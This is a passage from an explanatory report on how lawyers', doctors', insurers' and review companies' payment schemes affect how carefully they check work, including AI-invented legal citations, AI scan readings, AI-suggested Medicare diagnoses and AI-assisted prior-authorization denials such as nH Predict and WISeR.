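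The new click box doesn't change anyone's fee, and lawyers may soon click it without reading it. But lawyers who have clicked it will find it harder to claim they misunderstood the tool, which might lead to larger penalties.

### Plaintiffs' lawyers and small firms

Most firms that courts have caught are much smaller than Morgan & Morgan. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which a court or an opposing lawyer said or suspected that AI had caused errors in a lawyer's filing. She excluded another 160 cases involving people without lawyers. For each of the 114 cases, she identified which side had made the filing and the size of the law firm. Some cases involved several firms, so the sample included 129 firms, two of which were government offices.

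| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's side | 64 cases | 56.1% |
| Defendant's side | 35 cases | 30.7% |
| Other, such as bankruptcy or family cases | 15 cases | 13.2% |
| Lawyers practising alone | 65 firms | 50.4% |
| Firms with 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 firms | 39.5% |
| Larger firms and government offices | 13 firms | 10.1% |

These figures don't show that contingency fees lead to poor checking, even though contingency lawyers mostly represent plaintiffs and often work in small firms. Pfefferkorn had no information about fees, and many plaintiffs pay by the hour. In Kritzer and colleagues' data, 210 plaintiffs' lawyers in injury and similar cases had contingency fees and 14 had hourly fees. In contract cases, 64 had contingency fees and 90 had hourly fees. Vaquill AI counted 135 contract cases and 76 injury and similar cases among the American database entries involving lawyers.

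There is also no count of how many AI-assisted filings each side makes. Leaving aside the "other" category, plaintiffs' lawyers made up 65% of Pfefferkorn's cases. If they also made 65% of the AI-assisted filings, they were no more careless than defendants' lawyers. Comparisons by firm size have the same problem. Most American law firms are small, so most of the firms in any such list would probably be small even if small firms checked as carefully as large ones.

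Fees could also affect which errors are discovered. A defence lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for checking the plaintiff's citations, while a contingency lawyer earns nothing directly for checking the defendant's. If each side had filed 100 briefs with invented cases, and 64 of the plaintiffs' and 35 of the defendants' had been caught, the totals would match Pfefferkorn's, and plaintiffs' lawyers would look worse despite making the same number of mistakes. Judges and their clerks also look for false citations, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

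Small firms may also start with worse drafts. Of the 34 cases where Pfefferkorn could identify the tool, about half involved ChatGPT. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free version and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented or misstated 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a motion with nine citations has about a 46% chance of containing at least one error, if errors occur independently.

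That is far above the 9.4% chance of a serious error at which even the flat-fee lawyer in the worked example starts to check, although not every bad citation is a serious error. Many of the lawyers Pfefferkorn studied didn't realise the tools could be wrong, so their cases are better evidence of misplaced trust in AI than of the effect of fees.

### The latest counts

The number of known cases has grown quickly since Pfefferkorn's study. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports about 712 decisions worldwide as of late December 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Vaquill AI's October count includes 587 American entries involving lawyers, so Pfefferkorn's sample is less than a fifth of what is now available.

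New cases seem to be getting less frequent. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. The latest figures may still rise, however, because Charlotin seems to find many decisions months after courts issue them. The four quarters total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the total in late December.

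Courts could see fewer invented cases even if lawyers don't check more. If AI tools make half as many mistakes and lawyers check exactly as before, half as many false citations will reach a court.

### Data that would settle it

A proper test would start with a random sample of court filings, instead of the ones where somebody noticed a problem. If 1% of filings by hourly lawyers and 1.5% of filings by contingency lawyers cited an invented case, researchers would need about 7,700 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI could do much of the checking. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web caught every non-existent case, although it caught only 18% of wrong page references.

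Researchers would also need to know how each lawyer was paid. Contract disputes would suit this research because plaintiffs use both kinds of fee in otherwise similar cases. It would be even better to compare the same lawyers' work for hourly and contingency clients, as Agan and colleagues did with appointed and private clients. A state that lowers its cap on contingency fees would provide another test. If a share of the award encourages checking, errors should increase after the change, especially in small cases.

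Researchers could test this theory by asking firms for a sample of AI-written medical summaries from closed cases and comparing them with the original records. Looking only at invented citations wouldn't be enough, since contingency fees should do more to prevent errors that nobody else would find. If the theory is right, contingency lawyers will have missed fewer injuries than flat-fee lawyers, and the difference will be largest where the injuries were worth the most.

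## Payment per patient and per service: experiments with doctors

Researchers who compare lawyers' fees rarely know how much work each case needed. Economists who study doctors' pay can avoid this problem in the laboratory, where they decide in advance what the right treatment is, assign the payment method at random and measure how far each participant departs from the right treatment. Most of these experiments compare payment per service (fee-for-service) with payment per patient (capitation) and measure the amount of treatment. At least one measures accuracy at a tedious task, which is closer to checking an AI system's work. None of the experiments described here gave participants AI, so any lesson about AI is extrapolated from other kinds of work.

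### Fifteen patients on a screen

*How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011) reports an experiment that many later ones build on. At the University of Bonn, 42 medical students played doctors, 20 of them paid per service (fee-for-service) and 22 per patient (capitation). Each student decided how many medical services, from 0 to 10, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. The screen showed how much money every choice would earn the student and how much the treatment would be worth to the patient, also in money.

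The patients' money went to a charity that treats eye disease, and after each session one student walked to the mailbox with the experimenter to see the cheque posted. In all, the students' choices raised €273.68, enough for about nine cataract operations.

A third of the patients did best with 3 services, a third with 5 and a third with 7. A student who cared only about patients would therefore average 5 services under either payment. One who cared only about profit would average 9 under fee-for-service and none under capitation. The students actually averaged 6.6 under fee-for-service and 4.4 under capitation.

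| Patient's need | Best number of services | Given under fee-for-service | Given under capitation | Benefit lost, fee-for-service | Benefit lost, capitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 15% | 7% |
| Medium | 5 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 9% | 15% |
| High | 7 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 6% | 17% |

Fee-for-service was worst for the healthiest patients, who got twice as much treatment as they needed, and capitation was worst for the sickest. With so few students, only the difference in losses for low-need patients is statistically significant.

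The profit on each service affected treatment more than the name of the payment did. For one illness, students paid per service earned the most by providing exactly 5 services. All 20 gave the right treatment to the patient who needed 5, but on average they gave too little to the patient who needed 7.

Concern for patients limited how far both groups pursued profit. Only 8% of choices maximised the student's profit, and no student maximised it every time. But only six of the 42 students always chose what was best for the patient.

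### Mixing the two payments

The payoffs in Bonn weren't symmetrical, so they can't show which payment tempts doctors more. In *The Effects of Introducing Mixed Payment Systems for Physicians*, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2015) made the two payments symmetrical, so that one service too many harmed a patient exactly as much as one too few. The 213 participants were also students, but only 32 studied medicine.

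The average patient again needed 5 services. Students provided 7.1 under fee-for-service, where 10 would have maximized their profit, and 3.3 under capitation, where 0 would have. They moved about 42% of the way from what patients needed to the most profitable choice under fee-for-service, and 33% under capitation. On average, patients' benefits didn't differ significantly between the two payment methods.

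Students then switched to a mixed payment of a lump sum per patient and a smaller fee per service. The idea comes from a 1986 model by Randall Ellis and Thomas McGuire, in which the doctor chooses the amount of treatment that maximises (1 − *α*) × *π* + *α* × *B*. Here *π* is the doctor's profit, *B* is the patient's benefit, and *α* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the doctor gives to the patient's benefit.

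Suppose a patient needs 3 services and the doctor's *α* is 0.4. Under pure fee-for-service, a fourth service pays 2 and costs the doctor 0.7, for a profit of 1.3, while the patient loses 1. The doctor counts the profit as 0.78 and the patient's loss as 0.4, and so provides the needless service. If the fee drops to 1.2, the profit drops to 0.5. The doctor counts that as 0.3, which is less than 0.4, so the same moderate concern for the patient is now enough to make the doctor stop at 3 services.

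| Payment per patient | Average services (5 is best) | Patients' benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per service | 7.1 | 27% |
| 3.6 plus 1.6 per service | 6.9 | 26% |
| 6.4 plus 1.2 per service | 5.5 | 9% |
| 8.4 plus 0.8 per service | 4.7 | 6% |
| 9.6 plus 0.4 per service | 3.7 | 20% |
| 10, whatever the treatment | 3.3 | 22% |

The two mixtures in the middle of the table removed most of the harm, while the other two removed little of it. The middle two worked partly because the experimenters knew the patients' needs and the doctor's costs, so they could make the most profitable amount of treatment close to the right amount. A real payer would have to estimate those needs and costs.

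*Physicians' incentives, patients' characteristics, and quality of care* (Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues, 2025) tested a bonus for coming within one service of the best number for the patient. The 107 participants included 20 practising doctors. The bonus reduced both overtreatment and undertreatment, and helped mildly ill patients most under fee-for-service and severely ill patients most under capitation. The data are from 2011 to 2013 and partly overlap with the team's earlier work, so the article isn't an independent replication. Like the mixtures, the bonus requires the payer to know roughly how much care each patient needs.

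### Are doctors more restrained than students?

*Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes* is more useful as a replication because it had practising doctors and students make the same decisions. Under fee-for-service, students who read a neutrally worded version of the task gave low-need patients 2.11 services too many, and students who read a medical version gave 0.96 too many. Every doctor gave these patients the right number of services.

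The doctors served medium-need patients less well, giving them about one service too few under both payments. Still, the results suggest that student experiments overstate how much needless treatment doctors will provide for money. Merely describing the work as medicine more than halved the needless treatment students provided.

But doctors in an experiment know that somebody is recording their choices, and the sums are small next to their incomes. Brosig-Koch and colleagues mention a related study in which 103 of 104 participants said the patient's benefit had motivated them, either alone or together with their own profit, but few doctors would tell a researcher that only profit had motivated them.

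*Custom-made health-care*, a similar experiment, found less restraint. Under fee-for-service, when providing 10 services was most profitable, participants provided about 8 regardless of what the patient needed. This was slightly too much for patients with high needs and far too much for those with low needs.

### One patient, 180 dentists

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent a man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich, who didn't know they were being studied. He brought the same X-ray to every visit. He had a small patch of decay that hadn't got through the enamel. National guidelines say that dentists shouldn't fill such a tooth, and four dentists who advised the researchers independently agreed.

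Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550 at the time. Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they recommended filling 13 different teeth.

Most Swiss dentists work for themselves and charge a separate fee for each treatment, mostly paid by the patient, so the result fits the laboratory finding that fee-for-service leads to overtreatment. The study can't show how much of the 28% fee-for-service caused, because none of the dentists worked under capitation. The researchers also couldn't test for undertreatment, since that would have meant leaving a patient without care he needed.

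The four advisers thought the diagnosis took almost no effort and left little room for error, which points to dishonesty rather than carelessness. But if all 50 dentists had read the X-ray correctly and just wanted to sell a filling, they would probably have agreed more about which tooth to fill. Some may have looked at the X-ray carelessly or read it badly.

Dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend a needless filling, which is the best clue to their motive. Each extra working day of waiting for an appointment cut the chance of a needless recommendation by more than one percentage point, so a two-week wait cut it by at least 10 points. Neither the dentist's price level nor the number of competitors nearby made a significant difference. Gottschalk and colleagues explain that a dentist with an empty chair gains from any filling that covers its costs, whether the margin is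 large or small. The mechanic with an empty workshop has the same reason to choose the longer job.

On half of the visits, the patient also mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer. This made no significant difference to the recommendations. Telling a dentist that they plan to show the X-ray to a chatbot may not protect patients much either.

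### When doctors' pay changes

Some governments have changed how they pay practising doctors, and Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues review several studies of these changes. In Denmark, general practitioners who began to receive fees on top of a payment per patient provided more tests and treatments themselves and referred fewer patients elsewhere. Dumont and colleagues found that when Quebec moved doctors from fee-for-service to a basic wage with reduced fees, the doctors provided fewer services but spent more time on each.

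The Quebec result is more relevant to checking, because it suggests that fees for each service had led doctors to provide more services with less attention to each. But longer appointments aren't necessarily better. Other field studies have found little effect of any kind. In one from Ontario, hospital use did not differ between fee-for-service and capitation.

### Accuracy at a boring task

In most of the laboratory experiments, doing the right thing takes one click. Lagarde and Blaauw (2014), in *Testing the effects of remuneration schemes and social benefits on doctors' effort*, made it laborious. They asked 132 medical students in Johannesburg to copy results from paper laboratory reports into a computer, in rounds of eight minutes. Each student worked under three payments in random order:

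- a salary of 125 rand for the round;
- fee-for-service, at 1 rand for each result entered;
- capitation, at 15 or 20 rand for each report, depending on its length.

None of the payments depended on accuracy, but for half of the students, each correct result also earned half a rand for a medical charity of their choice.

| | Salary | Fee-for-service | Capitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results entered, no benefit to patients | 148 | 199 | 188 |
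| Accuracy, no benefit to patients | 75% | 47% | 56% |
| Results entered, patients benefit | 145 | 179 | 171 |
| Accuracy, patients benefit | 86% | 63% | 71% |

Fee-for-service produced the most entries and the most mistakes. Without the charity, a fee-for-service round cost about 199 rand and produced 65 correct results that somebody needed, or roughly 3 rand each. A salaried round produced 101 such results at about 1.2 rand each.

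Helping patients made students more accurate under all three payment methods, but fee-for-service students who were helping patients still made more mistakes than salaried students who were not.

Part of the difference comes from speed, because people who type faster make more errors. After Lagarde and Blaauw adjusted for the number of entries, salary still had an advantage of about 10 percentage points over fee-for-service among students who weren't helping patients. The remaining advantage of capitation was too small to distinguish from chance.

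The experiment also allowed for overtreatment. Some results were already in the computer, and typing them again helped nobody but still earned a fee-for-service student 1 rand. Without the charity, these students re-entered 15 such results per round, compared with 8 on salary. Fee-for-service payment therefore led students to enter too many results with too little care.

Capitation in this experiment differed from the usual kind because students earned more by getting through more reports. In effect, they were paid a flat fee per job, like a lawyer who charges $100 per letter.

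The good result for salary also needs some caution, because a student who finished early couldn't go home or see a private patient, so carelessness saved only effort. Salaried doctors often have better uses for the time. Das, Holla and colleagues (2016), in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, sent test patients to clinics in rural India and recorded how many of the recommended questions and examinations each one received. Doctors who worked in both public and private clinics did better in their private clinics on every measure of quality.

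Payment is only one difference between the two kinds of clinic. Private patients can take their money elsewhere, for example, and public clinics may be more crowded. Higher prices were also associated with more thorough examinations and more correct treatment, but with more unnecessary treatment. The study is a good reason not to assume that doctors will work carefully just because they earn nothing extra by hurrying.

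### An AI reading of a scan

Suppose an AI system reads a chest scan and a doctor has to confirm the result. The doctor can glance at the AI's report in two minutes or read the scan properly in ten. The AI misses something serious in one scan in 200, and a doctor who reads the scan properly always finds it. Each missed finding costs $20,000 in harm and later treatment, and the doctor pays an average of $2,000 in penalties for it.

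The extra eight minutes cost $40 at $300 an hour. They prevent an average loss of $100 to the patient and whoever pays for later care, so the doctor should spend the time.

**Fee-for-service.** The doctor earns $60 per reading, however long it takes, so for the reading itself, fee-for-service works like a flat fee. A doctor with no other scans waiting loses $30 by reading properly, because it takes $40 worth of time and avoids only $10 in expected penalties. With a queue, the loss grows to $190, because in ten minutes the doctor could either read one scan properly for $60 or glance at five for $300, minus $50 in expected penalties.

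Under capitation, a practice that bears 20% of later costs saves $20 in those costs and $10 in penalties by reading the scan properly. That is $10 less than the time is worth, so a purely self-interested practice skips the proper reading. It would read the scan properly if its share of later costs were above 30%.

For a salaried doctor on a fixed shift with no target, the extra eight minutes require only effort and save $10 in penalties. The Johannesburg students were most accurate under these conditions. But if the hospital expects 30 scans an hour, the doctor has two minutes for each and can't read any of them properly.

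Follow-up tests need a separate calculation. Suppose the AI marks a spot on the lung and the doctor can order another scan. The scan costs $200 to perform, and an insurer would pay $350 for it. If the chance of serious disease is 0.5%, the scan's average benefit is $100, so it is wasteful. If the chance is 3%, the average benefit is $600, and the patient should have the scan.

| Payment | Reads the scan properly? (Should) | Orders the scan at 0.5% risk? (Shouldn't) | Orders the scan at 3% risk? (Should) |
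|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service, practice owns the scanner | No | Yes, for $150 profit | Yes |
| Capitation, 20% of later costs | No, by $10 | No | No, by $20 |
| Salary, no target | Probably | Probably, because it costs the doctor nothing | Yes |

Fee-for-service can therefore lead a doctor to both undertreat and overtreat the same patient, by reading hastily and ordering a needless scan. The two may also be connected, because a doctor who isn't sure whether the spot is real can either spend eight unpaid minutes studying it or order a scan and let somebody else decide. A salaried doctor can do the same but doesn't profit from the scan.

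If radiologists respond to spare time as the Zurich dentists did, a practice with an idle scanner will order more needless follow-ups, while one with a long queue will rush more readings. An AI system that shortens each reading could therefore reduce rushing but increase needless follow-ups.

The table assumes purely selfish doctors, but the experiments suggest that real ones will behave better. Concern for patients probably does more to stop doctors from ordering needless follow-up tests than from reading scans carelessly. The students in Bonn saw the patient's loss on the screen next to their own profit, and a doctor who orders a needless scan similarly knows which patient will have it. A doctor who only glances at the AI's report has no particular harm in mind, and the glance causes no harm on 199 scans out of 200.

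A mixed payment would help when scans are waiting. If the fee per reading fell from $60 to $30 and a lump sum made up the difference, the careful doctor would give up $70 in those ten minutes instead of $190. This fits the evidence from Quebec, where doctors spent more time per service when fees were lower. A mixed payment would not change the incentive for a doctor with no scans waiting, who would still give up $40 worth of time to save $10 and could go home early instead.

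## AI in Medicare: suggested diagnoses and recommended denials

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, mostly through fee-for-service. More than half of the people eligible choose Medicare Advantage instead, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member and the insurer pays for the member's care. This is capitation, which led students in the laboratory to give patients too little treatment. In Medicare Advantage, however, the government also pays the insurer more for members whose records show more illness. AI tools now suggest diagnoses to record and help insurers decide which requests for care to refuse.

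### How a diagnosis becomes revenue

For each member, Medicare pays the insurer a base rate multiplied by a risk score, which depends on the member's age and sex and rises with each recorded diagnosis that predicts higher costs. If Medicare paid the same for everyone, insurers would lose money on sick members and try to avoid them.

Suppose the base rate is $12,000 a year and a member's score is 0.5, so Medicare pays the insurer $6,000. If a doctor records heart failure and this adds 0.25 to the score, Medicare pays $9,000 the following year. The insurer gets the extra $3,000 no matter how much care the member needs.

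An insurer that uses AI both to suggest diagnoses and to review requests for care therefore gains from correcting some errors and loses from correcting others.

| Error in the AI's output | Effect on the insurer of correcting it |
|---|---|
| Misses a real diagnosis | Revenue rises |
| Suggests a diagnosis that the records don't support | Revenue falls |
| Recommends approving care that Medicare doesn't cover | Spending on care falls |
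| Recommends refusing care that Medicare does cover | Spending on care rises |

The second error leads to overcharging, with the government as the client. The fourth leads to undertreatment of the patient.

Suppose AI reads the records of 1,000 members and suggests one new diagnosis for each of 100 of them, and 20 of the suggestions are unsupported. Properly checking one record takes ten minutes and costs $50. Checking all 100 suggestions would cost the insurer $5,000 and reduce its revenue by $60,000. Searching the other 900 records for missed diagnoses would cost $45,000, but if it found 30, it would bring in $90,000. A purely self-interested insurer would search the 900 records and leave the 100 suggestions unchecked, even though the search costs nine times as much.

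Making the insurer repay doesn't fix this. Even if auditors found all 20 unsupported diagnoses, the insurer would only return $60,000 it should never have had, and it would still have saved $5,000 by not checking. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knew its claims were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Here that would be $180,000, so checking makes financial sense if the insurer thinks there is more than about a 36% chance of having to pay it.

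Two shareholder groups accuse UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, of making roughly this choice. Their lawsuit alleges that the company shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing (Hughes 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*) and that the audit had found $200 million in unsupported diagnoses (Potter 2026, *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*). At $3,000 each, that would be about 67,000 diagnoses. These are allegations, and in a separate federal case about UnitedHealth's reviews of medical records, a court-appointed special master concluded in March 2025 that the government lacked the evidence to prove its claims and recommended a ruling for the company.

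### Fuller records and unsupported diagnoses

Researchers call the tendency to record more diagnoses for the same patients "coding intensity". The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in 2020 that Medicare Advantage members had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. Congress requires Medicare to cut the insurers' scores by at least 5.9% to allow for this. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in March 2025 that even after the cut, coding would raise payments that year by about 10%, or $40 billion. In 2026 Medicare finished phasing in a formula that excludes many diagnoses the old one included, so the current figure may be lower.

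These estimates don't show how many of the extra diagnoses are false. Suppose 100 members have diabetes. Doctors in traditional Medicare, whose pay depends much less on diagnoses, might record it for 90 of them. An insurer's AI system finds all 100 and adds five people who don't have it. The insurer then reports 17% more diabetes cases than traditional Medicare would, although two-thirds of the extra diagnoses are correct.

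Even correct diagnoses can lead Medicare to pay insurers too much. Medicare sets the payment for each diagnosis using the records of patients in traditional Medicare. If those records identify only 90 of every 100 diabetics, the costs of the other ten count as ordinary costs of people without diabetes. An insurer that records all 100 then collects some of that money twice, once in the base rate and once for the diagnosis. A general cut to risk scores is a reasonable response to this problem but a poor response to false diagnoses, because it takes as much from an honest insurer as from a dishonest one.

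In October 2024 the health department's inspector general examined diagnoses that appeared only in health assessments, many of them done during home visits, or in reviews of records linked to those assessments. No other record from the year of the diagnosis showed any care for the condition. Insurers received an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023 because of these diagnoses. Either many of the patients didn't have the conditions, or they had serious illnesses that nobody was treating.

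AI note-taking tools could increase both kinds of extra diagnosis. They record an appointment and draft the doctor's note, and some also suggest diagnosis codes. Riverside Health, a hospital system in Virginia, reported in 2025 that after it introduced such a tool, doctors recorded, per visit, 14% more of the diagnoses that raise risk scores. A standard measure of their billed work, which largely determines fee-for-service pay, rose by 11%.

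Fee-for-service billing can rise because a visit that deals with three problems may justify a higher charge than a visit that deals with one. A busy doctor may have treated all three before but written down only one, in which case the AI note corrects an underpayment. Riverside's doctors may also have seen more patients once they had less typing to do. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether billing rose for these reasons or because of unsupported codes.

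A reviewer could distinguish more complete documentation from unsupported diagnoses by comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the visits, if the clinic keeps them. A diagnosis that the doctor discussed and treated is more complete documentation, while one that the tool took from an old prescription and nobody mentioned during the visit needs other support. But the clinic loses money whenever the reviewer removes a diagnosis, whether Medicare pays the clinic for each service or an insurer shares the risk payments with it.

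### nH Predict and the denials nobody appeals

The best-known dispute over AI and refused care concerns nH Predict, software from a UnitedHealth company that estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2026) describes a complaint from November 2023 that could cover thousands of people in 21 states. The lead case is that of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died the following year.

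UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that its medical directors decide what to cover under Medicare's rules. If so, how well the predictions are checked depends largely on how freely those doctors and their colleagues can disagree with them. *STAT*, a health news site, reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. An employee with that target has a strong reason not to look for errors in the prediction, whatever the insurer's formal policy is.

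In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims but let them pursue two: that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members, and that it breached its duty to treat them in good faith. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports that the company has since had to hand over internal information. The case was still under way in September 2026, when social media posts presented it as new and said UnitedHealth's AI had a 90% error rate.

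That figure comes from the complaint, which says that more than 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed. It also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were correct.

Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same limitation. There were 4.1 million denials in 2024, according to an article linked in Terzo's *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed about one in ten and won four in five of those appeals. An older inspector general report, mentioned in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, put the reversal rate at 75%.

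Appeals overturned about 328,000 denials in 2024, or 8% of all denials. If every reversal is counted as an error, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals would overstate the error rate among other denials. But the sickest patients, and those without family to help, may be the least able to appeal. Some reversals also follow new documents, so the original denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

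A random sample of denials avoids the bias that comes from looking only at those that were appealed. The inspector general sampled denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued during one week in June 2019, and found that 13% of refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 90%, but at the same rate, about 533,000 of the denials in 2024 would have been wrong. Even if every successful appeal corrected one of these, more than 200,000 wrong denials would have stood.

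Even a high reversal rate costs an insurer little when few people appeal. If members appeal one denial in ten and win four in five of those appeals, an insurer that wrongly denies $5,000 of care keeps an average of $4,600. Preventing that denial with a $50 check would cost the insurer $4,650. The same check would save it $4,950 if it prevented a wrong approval of $5,000.

### Medicare's payment from savings

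Traditional Medicare has the opposite problem. Doctors, like the Zurich dentists, earn more by treating more, and they have rarely needed permission first. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1% of spending on outpatient services and supplies needed prior authorization in 2023.

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial that increases review of certain services. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a technology company uses AI to help decide whether a request meets Medicare's existing rules.

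The government's case is partly about speed. In *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS says that some Medicare Advantage insurers reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear rules. The agency also points out that unnecessary treatment wastes money and can harm patients.

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation for each refused request:

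payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average recent spending in that area on a visit that includes the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company shouldn't get credit for savings that predate it. The quality multiplier depends on the company's score for accuracy, timeliness and other measures.

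With a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 5%, the payments would be:

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per refusal that stands |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 100% | 100% | $237.50 |
| 60% to 84% | 95% | $225.63 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $213.75 |

The company earns nothing for an approval. The worst quality score would cost it $23,750 on 1,000 refusals, and it could recover that amount with 112 more refusals that stand. The quality multiplier alone therefore gives it little reason to be accurate.

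This resembles a contingency fee, except that an injury lawyer takes a share of the money won for the client, while the WISeR company takes a share of the money saved on care the patient doesn't get. The contractors that normally review Medicare claims have no such stake. Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

### Does a careful review pay?

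CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* summarises several safeguards that CMS added. A licensed clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company isn't paid for a refusal if a resubmission within 120 days succeeds, and it must return the payment if a later appeal succeeds. CMS audits the decisions and can withhold payment, demand a corrective plan or remove a company from the programme.

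The requirement for clinician review applies to the decisions that most need it. Suppose AI recommendations to approve and to deny are each wrong 20% of the time. A clinician can glance at a recommendation for $10 or review it properly for $50, and a proper review always finds any error.

When the AI recommends approval, a proper review costs the company an extra $40 and has a 20% chance of turning the approval into a refusal worth $237.50. The review therefore brings in $47.50 on average, for a net gain of $7.50.

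When the AI recommends refusal, the company has much less financial reason to review the recommendation carefully. Suppose half of the wrong refusals would stand, and the company would approve the other half after a resubmission that costs it another $50 to review. Preventing a wrong refusal then costs the company $118.75 in expected payments and saves it $25 in later work. Including the $40 cost of the review, the company loses $58.75 on average for each recommendation it reviews properly. The review is still worth making if a wrong refusal costs the patient more than $200.

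Taking back the payment after a successful challenge removes the company's profit from a wrong refusal but doesn't pay for the review that would have prevented it. Even if every wrong refusal came back for another review, a careful first review would cost the company an extra $40 and save it only $10 in later work, on average.

Appeals are also harder to get than the list of safeguards suggests, because a patient can't formally appeal a refused prior authorization request. Under CMS's guide, the doctor has to provide the treatment and submit a claim, which Medicare will deny, before anyone can appeal. A doctor who isn't willing to risk going unpaid has to resubmit the request or give up. If the doctor gives up, the company keeps its payment, even for some requests it refused because of missing paperwork.

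A doctor can treat a patient without prior authorization, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The company earns the same 25% share if it denies the claim.

A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and wins approval for at least 90% of them becomes exempt from review for a year or more. The company then saves the cost of reviewing that doctor's requests but loses the chance to earn from refusing them. If 100 requests cost an average of $20 each to review, and eight refusals stand, the company spends $2,000 to earn $1,900 and has a financial reason to exempt the doctor. With a benchmark of $5,000, it earns $9,500 from the same eight refusals and has a reason to continue the reviews. Three more refusals would lower the approval rate to 89% and keep the doctor under review.

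These sums are for a company that cares only about money, but there is some evidence that clinicians' reviews do change decisions. In Texas, about 62% of requests are approved on first submission and 84% after physicians review them, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physicians thus approve 22 of every 38 requests that aren't approved at first, and the company gives up a possible payment on each. Some of these approvals may depend on extra documents, but the approval rate wouldn't rise this much if reviewers simply confirmed every recommended refusal.

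### The first results

*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) describes a study of electronic health records from the pilot's first six months. Patients in the six states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected from trends elsewhere, and use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the unadjusted changes.

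| Services | Six WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | Down 7% | Up 14% |
| Other services in WISeR | Down 22% | Down 4% |
| Services CMS planned to include but didn't | Down 2% | Up 5% |

The last row covers services that CMS left out of WISeR. If doctors in those six states had been cutting back for some other reason, use of these services should have fallen too. The difference is in the same direction as in the other two rows but is not statistically significant, so WISeR probably caused most of the drop in those rows.

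The effect shrank in the second three months. Michael Barnett, who co-wrote the study, thinks doctors may be adapting. They may have learned what paperwork the companies want, or patients may have received injections in May that they would otherwise have had in February. Neither the study nor the raw figures show whether the missing care was wasteful.

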